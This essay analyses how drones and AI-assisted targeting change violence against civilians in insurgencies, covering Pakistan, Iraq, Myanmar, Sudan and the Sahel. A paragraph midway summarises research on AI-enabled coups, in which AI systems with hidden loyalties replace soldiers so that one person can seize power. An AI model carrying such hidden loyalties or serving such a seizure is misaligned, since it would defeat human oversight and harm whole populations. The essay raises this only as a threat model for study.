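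| Mahmood and Jetter | Windy and calm days | Across Pakistan | More |
| Rigterink | Groups whose leader died or escaped | Worldwide | More in some months, if al-Qaeda's branches count |

All four may well be roughly right. Constant surveillance could have reduced attacks in the tribal areas while individual strikes provoked attacks elsewhere. The extra attacks Rigterink found happened mainly outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, where the drones over Waziristan could not stop them. Comparing hits with misses also can't show the effect of the threat of drones, since groups in both situations were living under it.

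The drones' effect on total violence is less clear. Mir and Moore estimate that drones reduced casualties by 51 to 86 a month, or about 600 to 1,000 a year. Mahmood and Jetter attribute 3,000 deaths to drones, or about 270 a year. These figures suggest that the drones may have prevented more harm than they provoked, but the two estimates cover different years, and Mir and Moore's casualties may include people who were only wounded.

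Most of this research also concerns a single campaign. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?*, by Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, looked more widely, at the eighteen countries that had acquired armed drones, and found no sign that having them increased terrorism. But countries that acquire drones probably also improve their armies in other ways, which could hide an effect of the drones themselves.

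The period also matters, because the CIA's campaign in Pakistan became much larger and better informed in 2008, when the United States sent more drones and surveillance equipment. Mir argues in his CISAC summary that the campaign worked because the attackers knew a great deal about the civilian population in which the militants were hiding, partly through help from Pakistani intelligence, and could act on leads before they went out of date. In Yemen, the United States lacked both advantages until 2013 because its drones did not watch the area continuously, Yemen's government could offer little help, and the rules for approving a strike were strict. This could explain why drones paralysed insurgents in Waziristan but seem mainly to have scattered civilians in Yemen, although nobody has studied both outcomes in both places.

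A war's politics can also affect whether selective violence deters insurgents or provokes them. In Vietnam, villagers could turn to a strong insurgency that governed much of the countryside, while the rebels in Chechnya were fairly isolated. Resentment may also be greater when the attacker is foreign, as Mahmood and Jetter suggest for Pakistan.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies tested AI-assisted targeting. The closest match is probably the Pakistan campaign after 2008, because AI could offer the two advantages that Mir describes. It can give a government detailed knowledge of a population from phone records and video, and it can shorten the time between a lead and a strike. A government that had lacked both might then frighten insurgents as the CIA did in Waziristan, and could reach Zhukov's threshold with less violence. But software would not replace the help that Pakistani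 intelligence gave the CIA.

The number of strikes would be much higher. The CIA carried out 420 strikes in Pakistan in eleven years, while Israel announced hitting about 430 targets a day in the first weeks of the Gaza war. At the CIA's pace, a resident of North Waziristan could go for weeks without seeing a strike and could conclude that the drones were after somebody else. Gaza is about 25 miles long, so at Israel's pace everyone there would have been within fifteen miles of many strikes every day. The Yemen study didn't cover a campaign of hundreds of strikes a day, but its results suggest that fear would spread well beyond the people on the list. An army that allowed many bystander deaths for each target would also lose whatever advantage selective violence has over shelling, since people near a target would be in as much danger as the target.

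Fighters and bystanders would also find it harder to work out what the attackers were looking for. An insurgent whose friends die because of a pattern in their phone records may not know which habit gave them away, and may give up phones, meetings and travel. That would increase the kind of fear that Mir and Moore credit for the fall in attacks, but it would frighten everyone else for the same reason. An army that wanted to deter insurgents without driving people out of the surrounding villages would have to make its rule for choosing targets understandable, but most armies keep that rule secret.

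Cheaper targeting would also change which insurgents die. Drone campaigns first targeted leaders, and Rigterink's results suggest that killing leaders can loosen their control over violent followers. Software makes it practical to target the followers too. If Rigterink is right about the cause, killing followers should not have the same side effect and might reduce attacks. But it would also kill many more people, including more who were listed by mistake, and the evidence from Pakistan is of little use for predicting the effects of a campaign against thousands of low-ranking fighters.

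In Vietnam, the Air Force bombed hamlets with low security scores, and Dell and Querubin found that the bombing made insurgents there more active. A bombed hamlet was then likely to score lower at the next rating, which would have marked it for more bombing. Software that scores people could produce the same cycle. If a strike makes a dead man's brothers angry enough to contact the rebels, their phone records will show the calls, and the next list will include them. To commanders, the growing list would look like proof that the software was finding more of the enemy. They could check by comparing the relatives and neighbours of people who scored just above the threshold for a strike with those of people who scored just below it, much as Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of a threshold. If the first group later scored much higher, the strikes would be creating some of the enemies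 that the software found.

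## Whether armed groups and rulers that rely on machines still need people's cooperation

Armed groups and rulers have restrained their violence partly because they needed civilians to give them information and their own men to obey orders. An army that kills a village's children by mistake may get no help from the villagers in finding who planted the next bomb, and a president who wants a square cleared needs troops who will go. If sensors and software supply the information and machines do part of the enforcing, commanders and rulers may have less to fear from civilians who won't talk or troops who won't obey.

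### The theory that tips decide insurgencies

Kalyvas studied places where neighbours could often guess who had informed. Phones later let people inform with much less risk, and *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter 2008) built a theory around this from work on Iraq. It models a three-sided contest in which rebels choose how much violence to use, the government chooses a mix of force and public services, and civilians then decide whether to tell the government what they know about the rebels.

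The government in this theory is much stronger than the rebels but faces the identification problem. If rebels make life too dangerous, people turn them in, so rebels keep their violence just below that level. The government also has a reason to avoid killing civilians, even if its officers don't care about them, because each death may reduce the information it gets.

The theory relies on several assumptions, which Berman and Matanock (2015) set out in *The Empiricists' Insurgency*, a review of the research. It assumes that civilians matter for what they know, rather than for the food, shelter or recruits they could provide. It also assumes that they can inform anonymously and aren't too committed to one side to change their minds. Finally, it assumes that neither side deliberately terrorises them, which Berman and Matanock admit is an unusual starting point given how much research there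 is on massacres. These assumptions fit Iraq in 2007 better than Greece in 1944.

Some evidence supports the theory's predictions about services. In *Modest, Secure, and Informed*, Berman, Felter and colleagues (2013) found that development aid in Iraq reduced violence more where projects were small and troops were numerous. Berman and Matanock argue that a government can more easily withdraw a small project from a community that stops sharing information, and that tips are more useful to a government with enough troops to act on them.

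### Counting tips in Iraq

Armies usually keep records of tips secret, so for decades nobody could check directly whether killing civilians made people less willing to inform. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2021) used declassified reports of the weekly number of useful tips in 13 Iraqi provinces from June 2007 to mid-2008.

Many of the tips came through a national telephone hotline. Insurgents flooded it, and three out of four calls were harassment or death threats. They also checked people's phones at roadblocks, and would almost certainly have tortured and killed anyone they caught informing. Shaver and Shapiro's 2016 draft gives a typical count of 24 tips a week per province, including only those that operators had classified as valuable.

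Shaver and Shapiro compared the weekly change in tips with the change in civilian deaths a week earlier. They counted deaths during fighting, such as when a bomb meant for a patrol killed a family driving past. Luck largely determines how many such deaths occur each week, so a link between them and later tips is probably causal.

When insurgents killed one more civilian, a province produced about 0.2 more tips the following week. When the American-led coalition killed one more, it produced about 0.64 fewer, but this result was statistically significant only when some observations were given more weight than others. Both estimates were larger in the 2016 draft, at 0.5 and 0.8. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that people in Afghanistan also gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians.

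Based on the 2021 figures, a coalition that killed ten more civilians in a province one week would receive about six fewer tips the next week, a drop of a quarter from the usual number. A commander would notice the loss, because single tips often led to raids that captured weapons or important insurgents. One American counterintelligence unit reported that all of its operations resulted from tips.

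Suppose that software gave the same province another 240 leads a week. Losing six leads would then mean losing about 2% of the 264 total. The relatives of the dead would be just as angry, but the army would hardly notice that they had stopped informing. Condra and Shapiro thought attacks rose after coalition killings because people stopped informing. If they were right, an army with another source of information could kill civilians without seeing as many extra attacks, and would lose one of its practical reasons to be careful. But angry people could still join the rebels or hide them.

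### What happened when armies switched to vehicles

Armies have cut themselves off from civilians before. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, compiled data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40% afterwards, and other states' win rate was about as low in the later period.

Lyall and Wilson argue that armies became less likely to defeat insurgents as they came to rely on tanks, trucks and aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from local people, often brutally, and so learned who was who. Mechanised armies get fuel and spare parts from home and live on large bases, so they learn less about the people around them, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". After 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanised category of army cut the expected chance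 of victory by about half, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 89%.

They also compared two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols | 200 to 250 a day, mostly on foot | Fewer, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
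| Attacks by insurgents | About 5 a day | Highest known rate of any US Army division in Iraq |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st Airborne Division received no tips from Iraqi civilians in May 2003 and 370 a week by January 2004. The 4th Infantry Division often couldn't tell insurgents from other people, and the Army's inspector general found that it had rounded up whole villages. The 101st lost more than twice as many soldiers as the 4th in getting its information. Its officers noticed that tips declined near the end of their tour, as Iraqis cut ties with soldiers who would soon be unable to protect them.

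The comparison is only suggestive, as Lyall and Wilson acknowledge. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, so the division might have faced more attacks however it patrolled. Also, most of the internal records came from the 101st.

In a later study, *Rage and the Machines?*, Mehrl (2023) examined civil conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and found no clear evidence that governments with more armoured vehicles per soldier deliberately killed more civilians. They should have, if losing touch with civilians leads armies to kill indiscriminately. The best estimate was about 80 fewer deaths a year in a given conflict, but it is uncertain enough that a rise is also possible. Rebels did kill more civilians when the government had more armour, by an estimated 190 to 590 a year. Mehrl argues that stronger governments attract civilians'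 support, so weakened rebels use force to get supplies and keep civilians silent. Armour would then tend to increase the government's own killing by reducing its information, and to decrease it by making the government stronger.

Ryan Van Wie, an American infantry officer, and a colleague found that mechanised units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. Soldiers behind armour have more time to check their targets than soldiers in the open, who fire back at once. But Van Wie also found that information from civilians became decisive once an area had been cleared and the remaining insurgents were hiding among the population. In Ramadi in 2006 and 2007, an armoured brigade used its tanks to take the city, then put more soldiers on foot and opened 12 outposts among the residents.

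The history of tanks is a useful but imperfect comparison for AI. Tanks gave their crews protection and firepower, but did not replace the information soldiers used to get by talking to local people such as shopkeepers. Phone records and cameras replace some of it. AI might therefore spare an army the defeats that Lyall and Wilson attribute to mechanisation, while leaving its soldiers just as isolated from local people. Mehrl's result is a reason not to assume that isolated armies will kill more people, although the armies he studied still needed human informers to find rebels.

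### Why one side attacks civilians while the other holds back

Governments and rebels often face the same population but treat it very differently. Zhukov (2026), in *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, offers a model of why one side keeps attacking while its rival holds back. Civilians choose how much to help each side, and each side chooses whether to use violence to win that help. In a simplified form, a side's gain from attacking is

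b(λ − θ) + c(1 − λ) − k.

Here λ is the share of the attacker's violence that hits the rival's helpers rather than bystanders, and θ is how exposed the average civilian is to stray violence compared with targeted violence. The value of civilians' cooperation is b, and k is the cost of using violence. If λ is larger than θ, civilians side with the attacker because doing so protects them. If it is smaller, siding with the attacker offers no protection, so they help the rival.

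The remaining term, c, stands for what Zhukov calls outside options, such as foreign backers, oil money or recruits from elsewhere. A side that has them can wear down its rival's supporters with indiscriminate violence, even if that turns people against it. So a side attacks persistently either because it can aim its violence well or because it doesn't need local people's cooperation.

Zhukov tested this on 136 cases from 50 countries, though some wars count twice because two databases cover them. He estimated whether one-sided violence by the government was more persistent from month to month than one-sided violence by its opponents. It was clearly more persistent in 27 cases and clearly less persistent in 25. In 53 cases, the government's one-sided violence was clearly more persistent in districts where it was more selective, and no case clearly showed the reverse. In 16 cases, it was persistent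 even where the government was least selective, which Zhukov attributes to outside options.

He measures selectivity as the share of a government's attacks directed at armed opponents rather than civilians. This only loosely captures whether a government picks out the right individuals, since shelling a rebel camp also counts as selective. He also cites the timber and mineral revenues of Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia between 1989 and 1996 as an example of outside options. This example fits badly because Taylor was then leading a rebellion, and the estimate concerns violence by the government's side.

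Zhukov has better records for western Ukraine, where Soviet forces fought nationalist insurgents after the Second World War. In the fifth of districts where the Soviets were least selective, civilians suffered more than 93% of Soviet violence. The Soviets still kept up one-sided violence there more persistently than the insurgents did. Zhukov argues that they could do so because Soviet supplies and men came from elsewhere.

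### If the attacker no longer needs civilians

Zhukov's model gives civilians' cooperation a fixed value, b, which would fall if AI supplied much of the information that civilians used to provide. The following example uses invented numbers and is an inference from his model, not one of his results. It sets θ = 0.5 and k = 1, and compares a precise side (λ = 0.7) with a crude one (λ = 0.4). A side attacks if its gain is positive.

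| Value of civilians' cooperation (b) | Gain from indiscriminate violence (c) | Precise side | Crude side |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10) | None (0) | +1.0, attacks | −2.0, holds back |
| High (10) | Some (2.5) | +1.75, attacks | −0.5, holds back |
| Low (3) | None (0) | −0.4, holds back | −1.3, holds back |
| Low (3) | Some (2.5) | +0.35, attacks | +0.2, attacks |

If an armed actor attacks civilians only to make them cooperate, it attacks less when it needs them less. An actor that can target precisely stops because it has little left to gain. But if an actor also gains from hurting civilians, for example by emptying a district that shelters rebels, needing their cooperation less removes the restraint on an actor that targets crudely. If that need (b) falls further, to 2, the crude actor gains more from attacking than the precise one does, so precision is no longer an advantage.

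AI would probably change more than b. A fleet of drones paid for from the capital is an outside option, so c might rise. Drones may also reduce the cost of attacking by keeping soldiers out of danger, while better identification would raise λ and make selective attacks more rewarding. We can't tell from the model which change would be largest. It does imply that a government's aims will matter more when it doesn't need anything from the people it is fighting over. Zhukov suggests that researchers could use the rollout of surveillance technology to test his theory. The same research could also show whether governments treat civilians worse once they have another source of information.

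### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

Rulers also need their own forces to cooperate. In February 1986, soldiers in the Philippines refused to fire on crowds protecting a group of mutinous officers, and Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army decided not to shoot civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left the country the next day. Soldiers may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd, or because they expect the government to fall and do not want to answer for a massacre. Each refusal makes it safer for the next soldier to refuse.

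Rulers' need for soldiers' cooperation often fails to prevent repression. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese leadership imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. In January 2026, Iran's government found enough men willing to fire on protesters.

Machines could weaken soldiers' ability to block repression by refusing orders long before they replace every soldier. Suppose a ruler has 50,000 troops and needs 20,000 to clear the capital. If 70% refuse, only 15,000 remain and the operation fails. If drones and automated surveillance let each person do the work of four, the ruler needs only 5,000 and can succeed even if 90% refuse. The ruler could also fill those 5,000 places with the best-paid and most loyal troops.

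Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that once AI is more capable than people across the board, a leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person and seize power without winning anyone over, even in an established democracy. They also worry that developers could build hidden loyalties into AI, and that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Their proposed remedies include auditing systems for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several independent suppliers.

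One reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong raised the cynical possibility, without endorsing it, that politicians would use such safeguards as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. This is a fair warning about the safeguards, but it doesn't affect the argument about soldiers. A more basic doubt is whether machines can do what a coup requires. A drone can kill people in a square, but somebody still has to occupy the ministries, guard prisoners and run the ports. For now, the greater danger is that a ruler will need fewer loyal people, rather than none.

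Obedient machines could also save lives. Chae notes that some violence against civilians goes against commanders' wishes, as when soldiers take revenge or settle personal scores, and that weak armies are worse at preventing it. Drones don't loot or rape, so replacing undisciplined soldiers with machines might help civilians a great deal when commanders want restraint. But it also removes people who might have refused an order to massacre civilians.

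### What machines still need from people

The main counterargument is that machines depend on people too. Software that scores suspects learns from examples, and many of those come from informers, defectors and prisoners. If people stop talking, the examples go out of date. The effects take longer to appear than those of losing next week's tips, and a commander on a short tour might never notice them.

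Some local knowledge is also hard to get from sensors. An officer told Lyall and Wilson that his soldiers had come to know the shop owners, imams and abandoned buildings in their area. Another said that knowing the area's history and personalities made people confident enough to talk to him. A camera could find the abandoned buildings, but it could not build that confidence. Lyall and Wilson's 2009 claim that technology offered no shortcut to this kind of knowledge now looks too strong for places and routines, but still about right for whom to trust.

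Machines also need crews and mechanics. A tank takes four soldiers to operate, and the 4th Infantry Division had too few soldiers on foot partly because so many were busy with its vehicles. Drones need pilots, technicians and imported parts, and software needs engineers. These people can refuse, as soldiers can, but a government can usually look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Google left Project Maven. The Germans had no such alternative in Ermioni, where only the eighty people who met there could give them the names they wanted.

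The cooperation that software needs from ordinary people is also harder to withhold. A villager in Iraq who was angry with the army could decide not to call the hotline without giving anything up, and most people didn't call it anyway. To withhold phone data, the same villager would have to give up the phone, and with it work, banking and contact with family. Most people supply this data without deciding to, so killing their neighbours would do little to stop them.

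A government that wants to rule a place, rather than empty it, still needs its people to work, pay taxes and obey rules when nobody is watching. Money from elsewhere reduces this dependence, and Zhukov's results on oil give some idea of how much. The government's one-sided violence was clearly more persistent in districts with oil deposits in 12 of the 73 cases he could test, and clearly less persistent in two. Oil made no clear difference in the other 59.

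## What changes when rebels and militias have the same tools

Most of the arguments so far assume that the government has the drones and the data and that the rebels hide from them, which is less true every year. According to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, 469 rebel groups, militias, gangs and cartels had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reported that ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 that year.

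JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, learned to use drones quickly. In September 2023 it used a drone to drop two bombs on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Attacks by Mali's Tuareg-led separatists bring the total to 235 across four countries. The separatists' spokesman says Ukrainians trained them for 30 days in 2023. In April 2026 the two groups jointly attacked Mali's army and its Russian allies.

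People fly most of these drones by remote control, and the evidence that such groups use AI is thin. Rida Lyammouri, who studies the Sahel, said that armed groups there use AI models that run offline to write training material and press releases, and that such tools can help drones get past jamming, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*

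### Killing from a distance

Rebels who wanted to kill an official in a government-held city used to need a gunman there, somewhere to hide and a way out. With a drone, they need none of these. On 4 April 2024 Myanmar's rebels, who have been fighting the military since it seized power in 2021, sent explosive drones at the army's headquarters in the capital. Four days later they launched five at a base that the military's deputy commander was visiting. Neither attack killed a senior leader, and such raids can take a lot of time and equipment. An attack on an airbase in November 2024 took nearly a year to plan and used 24 drones, and the rebels lost a dozen in trials and in the raid, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025).

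Rebels can easily identify officials, whose names and offices are public. Informers are harder to identify, but rebels who bought or stole a phone company's records could search them for people who had called the police, and AI would make that search as easy for them as for an army.

In Kalyvas's model, people inform only when the chance of retaliation is low enough. To retaliate, the rebels must find out who informed and then be able to reach that person. Stolen data raises the chance of the first, and drones raise the chance of the second. The table uses invented figures for a villager thinking of informing the government. With Kalyvas's example values, the villager informs only if the total risk of retaliation is below 33%.

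| Who controls the village | Rebels can reach an informer, before drones | Rebels can reach an informer, with drones | Total risk before, if rebels identify half of informers | Total risk with drones, if they identify half | Total risk with drones, if they identify a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, completely | 5% | 60% | 2.5% | 30% | 12% |
| Government, mostly | 30% | 80% | 15% | 40% | 16% |
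| Both sides about equally | 80% | 90% | 40% | 45% | 18% |

If the rebels identify half of all informers, drones stop people informing in villages that the government mostly controls, which is where Kalyvas expects denunciations to be most useful. Even in villages that the government holds completely, people are close to the point where they would stop informing. But if the rebels can identify only a fifth of them, people inform everywhere, including in evenly contested villages where they previously kept quiet.

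Protecting informers would therefore depend more on secrecy than on soldiers. Governments have protected informers by keeping troops in their villages. They would also have to secure the telephone lines and databases they use for informers, because a single leak could expose informers in hundreds of villages at once. Rebels would have the same problem, since government drones can reach their informers too. Drones help each side kill the other's informers much more than they help it protect its own.

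Drones could also encourage some people to inform. A tip from a village deep in rebel territory was often useless because the government could not get there. If drones let the government strike there, a tip is more useful and the villager gains more from informing. If that gain were 50% larger, a villager would accept even the 45% risk in the table.

The model has two implications for violence against civilians. First, where people stop informing, armed groups lose their best source of names, so they will either rely more on phone records and scores or attack indiscriminately. Second, Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to fall mostly on places the rival holds, so weapons that can reach all of the rival's territory put many more civilians at risk. Helping whoever runs the town would no longer keep people safe from the other side. Civilians might help both sides a little, like the Vietnamese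 rice farmer, or leave.

There is little public data on drone attacks against informers, so the first implication is mostly untested. Sudan offers better evidence on the second.

### Sudan's drone war

Since April 2023, Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur. Both sides have drones and foreign suppliers. ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) lists Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as sources of the army's drone technology. The RSF gets drones from the United Arab Emirates through a network spanning Chad, Libya, Ethiopia and other countries. Amnesty International found Chinese weapons in Sudan that the Emirates had re-exported, according to allAfrica's *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN* (2026).

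Nathaniel Raymond, who runs a Yale laboratory that studies the war through satellite images, has described how the RSF used drones before it captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. Large drones flown from an airport about 150 miles away circled over the city, collected communications data to find where people were hiding, and stopped residents from calling for help. Small drones carrying explosives then attacked bomb shelters, mosques and community kitchens. One strike on a mosque killed 78 people, according to TV20 Detroit's *Sudan's drone war* (2026).

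In this account, a militia did much of what the earlier sections described armies doing. It used people's communications to find them, then attacked their hiding places. But pilots chose the targets, and Raymond does not describe any software choosing targets for them.

| Period | Counted by | Killed by drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ACLED | At least 2,670 fighters and civilians, in 515 strikes |
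| January to June 2026 | UN Human Rights Office | About 1,110 of the 1,390 civilians killed |
| July to October 2026 | UN Human Rights Office | Nearly 520 of the 840 civilians killed |

The UN figures come from allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), which notes that the true numbers are probably higher. They can't be compared directly with ACLED's, which include fighters. ACLED recorded 81% more strikes in 2025 than in 2024 and nearly 600% more deaths, so the average strike killed about five people, up from about 1.4. Deaths also come in bursts, with drones killing at least 306 people in the first three weeks of October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026).

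Between January and June 2026, the UN office recorded at least 39 drone attacks on markets and 16 on health facilities. Drones also hit fuel tankers or depots 17 times and civilian vehicles 20 times. On 4 March, a strike on a market and hospital in Al-Muglad killed at least 50 civilians, according to JURIST's *Drones strike civilians in Sudan, prompting UN concern*. On 20 March, a drone hit the teaching hospital in El Daein twice and killed 70 people, including 13 children. A Sudanese rights group blamed the army, which denied targeting the hospital. Two military officials said anonymously that the target was a nearby police station, but Raymond's team found the station untouched.

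Mistakes are unlikely to explain 39 strikes on markets in six months, though some of these strikes may have been mistakes, like the American strike on the school in Minab. ACLED explains them as an attempt by both sides to spread insecurity in areas the other controls. Bombing a market disrupts supplies to the rival's towns and shows that the rival cannot protect the people there. Between 20 October and 4 November 2026, the RSF is also thought to have struck power and fuel sites in 11 states, some of them far from any front line.

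This is a serious problem for the hopeful view, because selective violence requires an armed actor that wants to hit particular people, and the attackers in Sudan often seem to have wanted to hit places. Accurate weapons let them do so from farther away. Drones also did not replace older methods of killing. ACLED recorded more than 4,200 civilians killed by the RSF in the first eleven months of 2025. Even if the RSF had carried out every drone strike that year and everyone killed in them had been a civilian, more than a third of those civilians would have died by other means.

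### Which kind of war cheap precision favours

Drones could also change how rebels fight, which affects how civil wars go. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) sorted 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004 into three types by "technology of rebellion", meaning each side's military strength and how the sides fight each other. In a guerrilla war, lightly armed rebels avoid open battle with a stronger army. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along a front. In the third type, militias and a weak government fight with light weapons, as in Liberia.

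| | Guerrilla war | Conventional war | Both sides lightly armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 113 months | 40 months | 49 months |
| Average battle deaths per month | 1,258 | 3,038 | 1,015 |
| Estimated chance of severe violence against civilians | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Most common outcome | Government victory (66%) | Rebel victory (about 40%) | Draw (50%) |

The estimates for violence against civilians come from a second, larger dataset. The results on who wins vary with the dataset, so they are less reliable than the others. Balcells and Kalyvas attribute the differences between types of war to the rebels' weakness. Guerrillas survive only if civilians don't denounce them, so both sides use violence to control what civilians do. Rebels who can fight in the open depend less on civilians.

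If drones let rebels attack army bases, some guerrilla wars should become conventional. Judging by the table, those wars would be shorter and easier for rebels to win, with more battle deaths but less harm to civilians.

Myanmar partly fits this prediction. The army had spent decades fortifying towns and hilltops, and the rebels had no jets and little artillery to dislodge it. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, argues that drones helped the rebels move from guerrilla war to taking and holding territory. In the first eight months of 2024, they captured nearly a hundred towns. Arnold acknowledges other causes too. The uprising had wide public support, three experienced ethnic armies had joined it, and the military was short of soldiers. Many newer groups had drones but too little ammunition to take fortified positions.

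Sudan's war fits less well. It has had front lines and two well-armed forces from early on, and it has already lasted about 44 months, slightly longer than the average conventional war in the table. ACLED recorded 27 drone strike events around the besieged city of El Obeid in June 2026, the most in any month of the war, but judged that neither side could break the deadlock. Drones may make it hard for either army to gather enough troops for a decisive attack.

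Foreign support may also explain the deadlock. Balcells and Kalyvas found that wars lasted about twice as long when rebels had substantial foreign support, other things being equal. Support for governments also seemed to lengthen wars, though the evidence was weaker. Cheap drones make foreign support easier to give, since a sponsor can send crates of parts and a few trainers.

The prediction that conventional wars involve less violence against civilians may also no longer hold. In the wars that Balcells and Kalyvas studied, most heavy weapons were presumably used at the front. In Sudan, drones have hit markets, hospitals and power stations far behind the front. A conventional war with long-range drones could combine high battle deaths with the violence against civilians that used to be more typical of guerrilla wars.

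Rebels with only a few drones may remain guerrillas, holding no towns but able to kill an official or set fire to a fuel depot from miles away. They would be harder to defeat but still unlikely to win, and guerrilla wars are already the longest type of civil war.

### Will militants adopt autonomous weapons first?

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that militants have less reason than states to wait for accurate autonomous weapons. He identifies three things that discourage armed actors from using a weapon that picks its own targets: it may hit the wrong target, an expensive system may be wasted, and killing the wrong people has political and moral consequences. All three matter less to a group that uses cheap weapons and is willing to attack crowds.

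Such a group also doesn't need the best AI. Models that anyone can download run on simple devices, with no company monitoring their use. Fishman thinks they can already distinguish vehicles by size, or people by visible features such as clothing. He doubts this would help much against soldiers in Ukraine, who hide and use countermeasures, but thinks it could be disastrous among civilians. He expects attacks of this kind within a few years. He discloses that his company sells safety services to AI firms, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

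If Fishman is right, the first autonomous weapons that militants use will make indiscriminate violence easier, not selective violence. A drone that attacks people because of how they dress or look chooses victims by group rather than by what they have done, even if it never misses. Identifying a particular informer would take a photograph or a phone signal, and someone would still have to say who the informer is.

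The evidence that states are more careful is weaker. Fortify Rights, a human rights group, documented 304 attacks on civilians by Myanmar's military with powered paragliders and small gyrocopters between December 2024 and January 2026. Mizzima's *Fortify Rights report describes Myanmar junta's increased use of paramotors and gyrocopters* (2026) reports that these aircraft drop unguided explosives. Newsday reported that ACLED lists about 350 incidents involving such aircraft over roughly the same period, but classifies only about a third as attacks on civilians. Mali's government says its drone strikes are precise and hit only terrorists, but Vandermeersch's *A Recurring Pattern* (2026) presents evidence that contradicts this.

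Militant groups also differ, and Fishman himself notes that many calibrate their violence carefully. Guerrillas who need villagers to hide them have a strong reason not to release a weapon that might kill those villagers. Groups that don't depend on the people they would attack are the most likely to accept crude autonomous weapons, either because they have foreign sponsors or because they operate in a community they regard as hostile.

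### Why governments may keep their lead

The main counterargument is that governments can copy what rebels do and then outspend them. Myanmar is the best example. Its rebels had carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes by mid-2025, and for years the army had no effective response. The army then formed a drone unit with Chinese and Russian training, copied some of the rebels' designs and installed jammers at almost all its major bases. It also asked China to block exports of drone parts. The price of the agricultural drones that rebels convert into weapons roughly doubled, from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250. One small rebel group went back to fighting on foot after losing seven drones to jamming.

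By early 2026 the army had carried out 40 of the 55 drone strike events that Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* recorded over eight weeks, and 26 of those 40 targeted civilians. ACLED had earlier counted at least 191 people killed by the army's drone strikes up to May 2025, at least 158 of them civilians. That count leaves out strikes during fighting, which ACLED classes as battles, so the civilian share of everyone killed by the army's drones is probably lower than these figures suggest.

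Governments have an even bigger lead in data, which rebels have to steal, buy or gather, as the RSF did over El Fasher. Autonomous guidance would weaken the advantage that jamming gives governments, but it would not give rebels access to government records.

Mali's government has not kept its lead. It has Russian support and its own drones, yet its foreign minister said in November 2026 that the army's ability to adapt to drone attacks had become "a critical issue". Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish where the rebels got their drones, but experts told them the groups buy commercial models and smuggle them through the desert. Myanmar's rebels lost ground partly because a powerful neighbour helped cut off their supplies. A government without such a neighbour may find it much harder to catch up.

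Jamming also has limits. During the siege of Falam, in western Myanmar, the army left its jammers on, and the rebels captured its last base there with small arms instead. The army's best jammers reach about 1,000 metres, which may be enough to protect a general on a base, but not the people in nearby villages who tell the army where the rebels are.
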